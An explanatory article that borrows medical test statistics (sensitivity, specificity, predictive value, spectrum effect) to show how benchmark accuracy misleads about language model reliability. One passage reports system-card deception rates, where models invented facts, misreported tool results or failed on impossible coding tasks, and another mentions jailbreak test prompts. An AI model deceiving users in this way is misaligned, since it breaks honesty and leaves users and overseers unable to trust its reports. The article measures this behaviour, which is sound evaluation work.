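# Why a single accuracy number misleads about the reliability of general-purpose AI

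## What do accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and predictive value mean?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply to a prompt. Chatbots and AI assistants run on language models. A model's accuracy is the share of test questions it answers correctly. Developers and journalists usually give accuracy as one percentage, as in "this model is 91% accurate". The percentage comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring models.

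Doctors recognized the problem with a single accuracy percentage long before AI developers did. They split it into sensitivity, specificity and predictive value, and medicine has scored diagnostic tests in much the same way since the 1940s. The same measures work for much of what AI systems do, but not all of it.

### What the percentage averages over

To measure a model's accuracy on a benchmark, an evaluator sends it each question, compares the reply with the correct answer, and divides the number of correct replies by the number of questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for 28 model set-ups on 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Scores ranged from 67.71% to 96.86%. The denominator was always 1,273, so a refusal,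 a cut-off reply or a server failure that outlasted ten retries lowered the score as much as a wrong answer did.

To measure a model's accuracy, an evaluator has to decide how to word the prompt, how long to let the model reason, whose servers to run it on and how many times to ask each question. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), says evaluators should record all of these choices and that mean accuracy is not enough on its own. Repetition matters because a model's replies vary from run to run, even at the setting that should make them least random. Suppose a model gets a question right on 70% of independent tries, and the evaluator asks it five times. Averaging the tries gives an expected score of 70%. The expected score rises to about 84%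 if the question counts as solved when most of the five replies are right, and to 99.8% if one right reply is enough.

Equal scores can also come from different behaviour. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set asked about small tables of data, the other about whether logical arguments were valid. On the tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, and their results varied more between questions. On the logic problems, they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that consistency matters because users can work around failures that always fall on the same identifiable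 tasks, but not failures that move between tasks. It also points out that accuracy counts all failures equally, so a reply in the wrong format lowers the score as much as a deleted production database.

Accuracy also depends on how answers are graded. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four small, older models on open trivia questions, using an automatic scorer that compared each reply with a list of accepted answers. Two of the models scored almost the same, at 42.7% and 42.8%. But the scorer was missing correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and one of the two models was wordier than the other. After the scoring was fixed, the same replies scored 56.0% and 47.8%.

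### The two-by-two table

A diagnostic test for a condition returns a yes or a no, and the patient either has the condition or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Patient has the condition | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | True positive | False positive |
| Test negative | False negative | True negative |

To fill in the table, researchers need a way to establish who is really ill, such as a biopsy, surgery or long follow-up. *How to Use an Article About a Diagnostic Test* (Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, 1994), a guide for clinicians, calls this the reference standard. In a benchmark, the reference standard is the answer key or whatever else the graders treat as the truth. Because no reference standard is perfect and no study tests everybody, *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (Barton, Ethier and colleagues, 2017)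 distinguishes a test's real sensitivity in a population from a study's estimate of it.

The definitions themselves are short:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).
- Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the condition.
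- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false negatives).

Sensitivity and positive predictive value have the same numerator, and people often confuse them. In *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* (1975), Feinstein traced the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" to a 1947 paper by Yerushalmy on how radiologists vary in their readings. He complained that both measures start from patients whose diagnosis is already known, while a working doctor starts from a test result and wants to know whether the patient has the disease.

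Accuracy is the share of all results, positive and negative, that are right. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, write it as a weighted average:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

The ill contribute the sensitivity, the healthy contribute the specificity, and the weights depend on how many of each happen to be in the group. Predictive value comes from Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a positive result given illness into the probability of illness given a positive result:

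positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The top line is the true positives as a share of everyone tested. The bottom line adds the false positives. (For negative predictive value, put (1 − prevalence) × specificity on top, and the same plus prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) underneath.)

In a hypothetical example, a specialist clinic gives a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 10,000 people, half of whom are ill. A general screening programme gives the same test to 10,000 people, of whom one in a hundred is ill.

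| | Clinic, 50% ill | Screening, 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 4,500 | 90 |
| Ill, test negative | 500 | 10 |
| Healthy, test positive | 500 | 990 |
| Healthy, test negative | 4,500 | 8,910 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 8.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 90% | 99.9% |

The test is 90% accurate in both places, but a positive result is right nine times in ten at the clinic and only about one time in twelve in the screening programme. This is because the screening group includes 9,900 healthy people. A 10% error rate among them yields 990 false alarms, far more than the 90 real cases the test finds.

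In the screening programme, a test that called everyone healthy would be 99% accurate, nine percentage points more than the real test, but would find no one who was ill. A language model can score highly in the same way. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that searches medical notes for a condition documented in only 5% of them. The model reaches 95% accuracy by always answering "negative".

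Accuracy stayed constant in the table only because sensitivity and specificity were equal, which they rarely are. Grunau and Linn work through the example of the exercise electrocardiogram, a test for coronary disease with a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%. As prevalence rises from 5% to 50% to 90%, the test's accuracy falls from 89% to 76% to 63%. The predictive value of a positive result, calculated from their counts, rises from 26% to 98% over the same range, so a doctor who used accuracy to decide where to trust a positive result would trust it most where it is least reliable.

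### AI systems as yes/no detectors

The medical terms apply directly when an AI system is a detector, whether of fraud, banned images or disease. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model made one particular diagnostic distinction with a hit rate (sensitivity) of 0.864 and a false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) of 0.009. These figures are rough because the benchmark was small. By Bayes' rule, a positive result at these rates would be right about 99% of the time if half the patients were ill, but only about 49% of the time if 1% were.

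Unlike a blood test, a detector that runs on a language model can change when the request is reworded. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) covers 15 models that had to say whether a clinical text contained an error. On at least one dataset, seven of them leaned towards "yes" with a neutral prompt and towards "no" with a conservative one. Because the dataset, and therefore the prevalence of errors, stayed the same, the share of flagged texts can only have changed because sensitivity, specificity or both changed. Language mattered too, with one small model flagging 36% of texts in Chinese and 69% in Japanese, although different datasets may account for some of that gap. Sensitivity and specificity figures for such a detector therefore describe a particular model used with a particular prompt.

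### Confidence as a test for being right

Most questions people ask a chatbot are open questions, not yes/no ones. The question of who wrote a certain novel, for example, has one right answer and an enormous number of wrong ones, none of which is a false positive or a false negative in any useful sense. Cacioli notes that an open question has no equivalent of the healthy patient, because "nothing here" is never the right response. We can therefore calculate accuracy for such questions, but not sensitivity or specificity.

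Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value can still describe how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Each answer is the patient, being right is the condition, and the model's confidence is the test. An answer tests positive if the model's confidence in it is above some cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that test positive, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that test negative. Prevalence is the share of answers that are right, which is the same as accuracy if the model always answers. The positive predictive value is the probability that a confident answer is right, which is usually what the reader wants to know.

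Freyer and colleagues report how often 13 "decision models", which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each, were wrong when highly confident. Among answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.71% for the best model to 12.77% for the worst. In medical terms, the predictive value of high confidence, meaning the share of these answers that were correct, ranged from about 87% to 98%.

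Part of such a spread can come from how good the confidence signal is and part from how often the model is right in the first place. Imagine a cut-off that passes 90% of a model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. On questions where the model is right 90% of the time, a confident answer is right 98.8% of the time. On a harder set, where the model is right half the time, the figure is 90%. Where it is right only one time in ten, a confident answer is a coin toss. The signal separates right from wrong equally well in all of these cases. (Whether a stated confidence of 90% ought to mean right nine times in ten is a separate matter, called calibration.)

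A score for a model's confidence is different from a score for its diagnoses, though the two are easy to confuse. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) measures how often a right answer carries a higher probability than a wrong one. It warns that this is not a measure of diagnostic performance, although doctors use a statistic of the same name for that purpose. In the study of metacognitive sensitivity, for example, GPT-5.5 made no errors when it had to choose a diagnosis, so nobody could score its confidence because there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

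These measures assume that an answer is either right or wrong, which is a simplification for long answers. Medical advice can be correct in every sentence and still omit a crucial warning. McKinney and colleagues accept that free text may have no single correct version, and describe graders who score it on several criteria instead. To turn those scores into a percentage of correct answers, someone still has to choose a cutoff. Feinstein showed how much the cutoff can change the result, using 1,149 cases in which a nurse felt a child's forehead or chest for fever and a thermometer then measured the temperature. Both methods sorted the children into no fever, minor fever and major fever. The nurse's touch had a sensitivity of 58% when any fever counted as positive, 41% when only major fever did, and 83% when cases rated minor by either method were left out.

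### Questions as patients

The loosest way to apply these terms to AI may also be the most useful. It treats the model as the test and the benchmark's questions as the patients. Hard questions correspond to early, faint cases of a disease, since advanced cases are usually easier to detect. Jaeschke and colleagues observe that almost any test can tell healthy people from severely affected ones, so a study confined to those two groups shows very little. Their example is a blood marker that was raised in 35 of 36 people with advanced bowel cancer but did far worse when researchers tried it on earlier cases and on other diseases. Sensitivity and specificity themselves therefore vary with the mix of patients, as Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978. Similarly, a benchmark full of easy questions can make a model look more reliable than it is.

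The comparison with medical tests is weakest on difficulty. A pathologist can grade a tumour without running the blood test, so the grade stays the same whichever test the hospital buys. But a question's difficulty depends on who is answering it, and a question that is hard for one model may be easy for another. Human ratings are the obvious substitute, but a rather poor one. *RIDE* (2025) finds a real but loose correlation of about −0.52 between people's difficulty ratings for mathematics problems and the average accuracy of a group of models, where −1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds an even weaker link. On most of its datasets, human measures of difficulty had little or no positive correlation with difficulty as estimated from models' answers, and several of the correlations were negative on MMLU-Pro,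 a widely used benchmark. NIST saw a similarly weak link when it ran 22 models on hard science questions whose writers had labelled them by difficulty, though it allows that the labels may be wrong even for people.

Evaluators can instead estimate difficulty from the models' own results, as NIST and both of the 2025 papers do. The estimate then describes how hard those questions are for those models, and a new model may fail on different questions.

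## How much does the score depend on which questions are asked?

A language model's score can change by tens of percentage points when only the questions change. Medicine had this problem in the 1970s, when blood tests that had looked excellent in early studies turned out to be of little use with ordinary patients.

### A cancer test that disappointed

Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a protein that some tumours release into the blood. In the example from Jaeschke and colleagues, its sensitivity for advanced bowel cancer was 97%, high enough to make a blood test for cancer seem feasible.

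Researchers then tested for CEA in other groups of people. *Tumor biomarkers for diagnosis, prognosis and targeted therapy*, a review of the field, reports that Lo Gerfo and colleagues measured it in 674 hospital patients in 1971 and found high levels in many diseases besides cancer. In *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population* (1975), Stevens, Mackay and Cullen tested blood samples from 956 elderly people in Busselton, Western Australia, who had not been selected for illness. Forty-four samples were positive. Over the next four years, six of those 44 people died of cancers associated with CEA, while 18 of the 912 people with negative samples developed such cancers.

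So the test had flagged six of the 24 people with a recorded cancer, a sensitivity of 25%, and about one positive result in seven came before a fatal cancer. The 25% slightly understates the test's sensitivity, though not by nearly enough to close the gap with 97%. Some of the cancers had probably not begun when the blood was taken, and when doctors examined 21 people who had tested positive but still felt well, they found two more cancers.

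Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests had looked promising at first and then proved worthless. They found two common faults in the studies they reviewed. The first, which Jaeschke and colleagues later warned clinicians about, was that too narrow a range of patients inflated the results. Doctors send people for testing when the diagnosis is unclear, so a useful test has to catch early tumours and also come back negative in people with other diseases that cause similar symptoms. The second fault was that researchers did not always interpret the test and make the final diagnosis independently, so knowledge of one could influence the other. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought that better studies might have prevented the early optimism about CEA, a blood test for cancer, and the disappointment that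 followed.

Decades after the warning, studies still have this problem with how they choose patients. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* puts CEA's pooled sensitivity for colorectal cancer at 53% and its specificity at 86%, but rates 40% of its 151 studies as having a high risk of bias in patient selection. *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer*, another review, warns that some studies compared cancer patients with healthy people and others with people who had benign bowel disease. *Potential of Fecal Carcinoembryonic Antigen for Noninvasive Detection of Colorectal Cancer*, which covers a newer version of the test that uses stool samples, found that every study had recruited people with an existing diagnosis and none had tried the test in real screening.

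### Why the patients change the result

Predictive value depends on prevalence, as the clinic and screening example showed. But sensitivity is calculated only from ill people, so there is no obvious reason for it to change with the number of healthy people tested.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's error rates depend on who is tested when the trait varies continuously, as blood sugar does. Say a person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is 7.0 millimoles per litre or more. Because measurements are never exact, someone at 7.1 could easily come out at 6.9, while someone at 12 will almost certainly test positive and someone at 4.5 will almost certainly test negative. Most of the mistakes therefore fall on people near the threshold, and the error rates depend on how many such people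 are tested.

Usher-Smith and colleagues first simulated moving the whole population's average up and down while keeping the line between healthy and diseased in the same place. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by as much as 30%. When the disease is rare, most people who have it are only just over the line, so the test misses more of them and sensitivity falls. Most healthy people are then far below the line, so specificity rises.

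Another population had two separate humps, one of clearly healthy people and one of clearly ill people. There, the test's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the single-hump population. In both populations 20% of people were ill, so a doctor who knew only the prevalence could not predict the difference.

Correcting for prevalence can still give a misleading answer if a test's sensitivity and specificity were measured in the wrong patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One published study compared infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from the orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The doctor knows that only about 10% of his own patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, so he applies Bayes' rule and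 concludes that a positive result is right 78% of the time. A second study of the same test in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With those figures, the same calculation shows that a positive result is right only half the time.

Researchers have measured gaps of a similar size. Moons and colleagues, whose work Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, studied an exercise test for coronary artery disease. The test's positive likelihood ratio was 3.8 in patients with higher systolic blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower. This ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease. For a patient with a 20% chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise the chance to about 49% in the first group and 81% in the second.

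In a review of 23 meta-analyses, also cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in only about a third. Where there was a link, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. At that rate, specificity would be 4 to 20 points lower in a group with 45% ill than in one with 5% ill.

### "Effect" or "bias"?

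Medical writers use two names for this. The older, "spectrum bias", grew out of Ransohoff and Feinstein's paper, although they did not use the phrase. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because a test really does perform differently in different groups. A study that reports 97% in hospital patients may be correct for that group.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect. They call it a spectrum bias only if it also changes the likelihood ratio, and with it the probability of disease after the test. Sensitivity and specificity can differ without changing the likelihood ratio. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive likelihood ratio of 8, and so does one with 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity.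 The second test misses far more cases, but a positive result raises the odds of disease by the same factor. Elie and Coste applied these definitions to cervical smears from 1,781 women. Infection with human papillomavirus, the setting of the study and the woman's age all affected sensitivity or specificity, but not all of those differences changed the likelihood ratios.

Applied to AI, the spectrum effect is the change in a system's measured performance when the mix of cases changes. Spectrum bias is the mistake of ignoring this change, for example by quoting a benchmark score as if it described everyday use.

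### Questions chosen because models fail them

Benchmark designers often choose hard questions on purpose, since a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. For example, SimpleQA, which ChatGPT's maker OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single agreed answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) describes how the questions were collected. The question writers could see how several OpenAI models answered, and they had to replace any question that none of the models got wrong. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, got about 38% right. Concluding that GPT-4o was wrong about most facts would be the CEA mistake in reverse, like judging the CEA test only on patients it was likely to miss.

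This kind of selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an older and a newer model are equally good. Each fails one question in five, and half of their failures are on the same questions. If an author keeps only the questions that the older model failed, the older model scores 0% on this set and the newer one scores 50%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of the model, acknowledges that the choice of questions affects the scores on two of them. One test uses jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to do something it should refuse. Attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the card says that lower refusal rates are to be expected for those models. The factual test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of previous models had flagged a factual error, and OpenAI warns that error rates on it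 will be much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that difference could come from how the conversations were selected, if Sol or similar models made the flagged errors, but the test can't show how much.

Removing easy questions lowers scores, just as adding hard ones does. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses a net score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. In October 2026 the firm released a new version without the "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Most models' scores fell, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes this to the change in the questions, not to any decline in the models. On plain accuracy, a model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions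 correctly scores 60%. If 200 questions that every model gets right are removed, it scores 400 out of 800, or 50%.

A model's score can vary widely between parts of the same benchmark. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, graders award points against a list of criteria for each conversation. OpenAI publishes a separate score for HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 of the conversations that models found especially difficult. Before any adjustment for answer length, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 out of 100 on the full benchmark and 34.2 on the hard set, which implies an average of about 62.6 on the other 4,000 conversations. It scored 95.4 on a third version, HealthBench Consensus, but that version uses a narrower set of criteria as well as a different selection of conversations.

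### One model, many error rates

In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reported several error rates for GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. They were measured on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and on the public benchmarks LongFact (detailed answers about concepts or about particular people, places and things), FActScore (biographies of notable people) and SimpleQA.

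| Questions | Web access | What the percentage counts | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-style prompts | Yes | Claims with a minor or major error | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT-style prompts | Yes | Responses with at least one major error | 4.8% |
| LongFact, concepts | Yes | Claims that are wrong | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | Yes | Claims that are wrong | 0.8% |
| FActScore | Yes | Claims that are wrong | 1.0% |
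| LongFact, concepts | No | Claims that are wrong | 1.1% |
| LongFact, objects | No | Claims that are wrong | 1.4% |
| FActScore | No | Claims that are wrong | 3.7% |
| SimpleQA | No | Questions answered wrongly | 40% |

OpenAI calls nearly all of these figures hallucination rates, but the 40% and the 0.7% are hardly comparable. The 40% is a share of whole questions, picked for difficulty and answered without web access, while the 0.7% is a share of individual claims in long answers written with web access. The fairest comparison is between the claim-level figures with web access, where OpenAI found an error rate on ChatGPT-style prompts four to six times the rate on the public benchmarks. These benchmarks were therefore the easier test, unlike SimpleQA. The questions may not explain the whole gap, since OpenAI graded the two sets by different procedures and counted minor errors explicitly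 only on the ChatGPT-style prompts.

How much web access helps also depends on the questions. It made little difference on LongFact, but on biographies it cut the error rate OpenAI measured from 3.7% to 1.0%.

Benchmark error rates can't be converted into real-use error rates with a fixed multiplier, such as five, because the ratio varies by model. For o3, the previous OpenAI reasoning model, the error rate on ChatGPT-style prompts was 12.7%, only two to three times its rate on the public benchmarks. As a result, GPT-5 Thinking looks about six times as reliable as o3 on the benchmarks, but not quite three times as reliable on ChatGPT-style prompts.

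OpenAI tested GPT-5 Thinking again four months later, as a comparison for GPT-5.2. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again describes the prompts as representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The journalist Lyubimova reports that its charts show 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its responses had a major error. These figures are less certain than the ones in the table because OpenAI's text doesn't give them. If they are right, the share of wrong claims fell by three quarters, while the share of responses with a major error rose by half.

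That combination is odd, because the average response in the first test contained about seven and a half claims. An error rate of 1.1% would then give about eight wrong claims per 100 responses. For 7.3 responses in 100 to contain a major error, nearly all of those wrong claims would have to be major and occur in different responses. More likely, the responses had grown longer or the grader had become stricter about what counts as major. The prompts may have changed too, and so may the model, since OpenAI says its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, the factual test of GPT-5.2 used the maximum reasoning effort and a search tool, which many users won't have switched on. Two tests with nearly the same description can evidently give quite different numbers.

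### Reweighting the score

If a score depends on the mix of questions, one remedy is to report a separate score for each kind of question and let readers supply their own mix. Epidemiologists do something similar, called standardization, when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one. They take the death rate in each age group and apply it to one shared age structure. For a language model, the groups of similar questions are called strata, and the formula is:

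score = Σ (share of stratum × accuracy in stratum)

The Σ means "add up over all the strata". Take two invented models and three kinds of question.

| | Everyday questions | Recent events | Specialist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 98% | 85% | 50% |
| Model Y | 94% | 88% | 62% |
| Share in the benchmark | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Share in everyday use | 80% | 15% | 5% |

On the benchmark's mix, X scores 0.10 × 98 + 0.20 × 85 + 0.70 × 50 = 61.8%, and Y scores 9.4 + 17.6 + 43.4 = 70.4%, so Y leads by almost nine points. On the everyday mix, X scores 78.4 + 12.75 + 2.5, or about 93.7%, and Y scores 75.2 + 13.2 + 3.1 = 91.5%, so X leads, although neither model has changed. If recent events stay at 15% of the questions, X remains ahead until specialist questions make up about 18%. A law firm and a family could sensibly choose different models from the same table.

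X's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 98%, depending on the mix of questions. Workado advertised 98% accuracy for its detector of AI-written text, and the US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 case against the company was mainly about this kind of difference, between the text behind the claim and the text customers would check.

The formula requires the real shares, which usually only the company running the system knows. It also assumes that every question fits into exactly one stratum, and that the model does as well on a stratum's questions in real use as on the benchmark's sample of them. The last assumption is the weakest, because the spectrum effect can also occur within a stratum. "Specialist questions" might mean textbook chemistry in the benchmark and obscure tax rulings in real use. Finer strata reduce this problem but leave fewer test questions in each.

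A benchmark built mainly from hard questions can't measure performance on easy ones precisely, even after reweighting, because it has too few of them. Suppose the benchmark above has 500 questions, of which only 50 are everyday ones. The everyday mix gives those 50 questions 80% of the weight. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their reweighted scores is about 3.2 points, so X's lead of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance.

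OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card sorts prompts into five domains, including law, current events, and finance and tax. It reports that with web access, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each domain. A reader who works in one of those fields can use the figure for that field without knowing how the prompts were divided among the domains.

The same card contains a much rougher correction. To check whether the model treats people differently depending on whether their names sound male or female, OpenAI uses more than 600 prompts that it chose to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones. It then divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in typical use. This is better than presenting the raw figure as typical. But OpenAI picked the prompts because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed a lot of bias on them, and the factor of ten may not hold for a newer model. Such a ratio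 can differ a lot even between two OpenAI models, as the factual tests of GPT-5 Thinking and o3 showed.

### The person asking

Benchmark questions are complete and clearly worded, but people often ask questions that aren't. Reweighting the benchmark can't correct for this if it has no incomplete or unclear questions to give more weight to.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. They asked each person what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would.

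When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. This was partly because people left out symptoms when they described the case. In many conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the person didn't include it in their final answer.

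The 94.9% was a correct measurement of the models, but it was a poor guide to what would happen when a member of the public used one. The study also tested whether simulated users, played by another language model, could replace real users. The simulated users did clearly better, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated how well real users would do.

The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all came out in the spring of 2024, and today's models are far stronger. Today's models may also be better at asking for the missing symptom, which would have narrowed the gap. OpenAI's more recent health tests don't show whether it has narrowed, because HealthBench grades replies to prewritten conversations and the longer mental-health conversations in the GPT-6 Astra card use simulated users. Another randomized trial with members of the public and current models would be much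 better evidence.

### When rankings carry over

There is still a good case for a single score. Many people who look at a benchmark want to know which model is better and don't need to know how often a model will be right in their own work. Rankings often stay the same when the questions change, even if the scores don't.

Much of the evidence comes from programs that classify images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, following the original methods as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined larger changes, including new sets of satellite and wildlife photographs. When each model's accuracy on the new data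 is plotted against its accuracy on the familiar data, the points often fall close to a rising line. This pattern held surprisingly widely, though there were exceptions, including a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

AA-Omniscience offers similar evidence for language models. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 (1 would be perfect). The scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, so here the scores themselves carried over, as well as the ranking of the models. That is reassuring about the benchmark, but both sets cover the same sort of question, so the result doesn't show how well the scores would carry over to other kinds.

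Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the neat line often appears only because the new data combine very different examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches the new data for groups of examples on which the models' scores don't follow the line. It found groups, sometimes containing more than half of the new data, on which the models that did better on the familiar data did worse. This can happen when a model learns a shortcut, such as recognizing cows partly by the grass around them. The shortcut raises its score on the usual photographs but lowers it on photographs of cows on a beach.

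A search for bad groups tends to find some in any large dataset, so their existence proves little by itself. Their size and the recognizable features their examples share are harder to dismiss. Someone whose cases resemble one of these groups would do worse by choosing the top-ranked model. This is the same situation as with models X and Y, except that here nobody had defined the strata in advance.

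Rankings of language models can flip in the same way. The GPT-5.2 card reports how often two successive models were deceptive, for instance by inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. OpenAI measured this on real ChatGPT traffic and on several sets of tasks designed to provoke deception.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
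| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Question about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Question about a missing image, flexible format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Web search that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking was much less deceptive than GPT-5.1 in ordinary traffic, but considerably more deceptive when an image was missing. OpenAI attributes part of the second result to the strict answer formats. If a prompt allows only a whole number, the model can't say that the image is missing without breaking the format, and the newer model put more weight on following the format. OpenAI also considers some of the coding failures arguably harmless. Still, a company whose software sends thousands of scanned forms to a model and occasionally fails to attach the scan would have had good reason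 to stay with GPT-5.1.

Even if models rank the same on every set of questions, the ranking doesn't show how reliable each one is. Suppose accuracy in real use were always exactly 20 points below accuracy on the benchmark. The ranking would stay the same, but a model that scored 91% would be right only 71% of the time. The score would still be good enough for choosing between two models, but not for deciding whether to check an answer before acting on it.

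## How likely is one particular answer to be right?

Someone deciding whether to check an answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be right. A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide, because it leaves out things the person can see, such as the topic, the wording of the question and the confidence stated in the answer.

Conditional reliability is the probability that an answer is right given what the user can observe, written P(right | x), where x is those observations. Any single answer is already either right or wrong, so this probability is the share of right answers among all the answers that would look the same to the user. Accuracy is the average of these shares, weighted by how often each kind of case comes up, as in the formula for strata, but the groups can be much narrower. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) take a similar view in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue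 that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from those conditions, and that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability.

An answer's chance of being right can depend heavily on its topic. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had annotators check 800 replies from real conversations with 25 language models in 2023. The annotators found a hallucination, defined broadly as anything false, self-contradictory or at odds with the question, in 31.4% of the replies. The figure was 60% for mathematics and for dates and calendars. Those models are long out of date, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Still, the average would have misled anyone asking about dates, because most replies on that topic contained a hallucination.

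The wording of a prompt can also affect whether the answer is right. *HACK* (2025), by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, tested three models on trivia questions that each model consistently answered correctly when asked directly. When the same questions appeared in a different but equivalent prompt, the models sometimes gave wrong answers, some of them with high certainty. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, so current models may be more consistent.

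A user can't keep adding details to x forever, though, because each one brings the group closer to the user's own case but leaves fewer past answers to compare that case with.

### Stated confidence as a test

The model's own confidence is the most convenient detail to use. Suppose a model marks 90% of its right answers as confident, but also 30% of its wrong ones. Here is what happens when it gives 1,000 answers in an easy domain, where 90% are right, and 1,000 in a hard domain, where 30% are right.

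| | Easy domain | Hard domain |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 810 | 270 |
| Wrong, confident | 30 | 210 |
| Right, not confident | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong, not confident | 70 | 490 |
| Confident answers that are right | 96% | 56% |
| Unconfident answers that are right | 56% | 6% |

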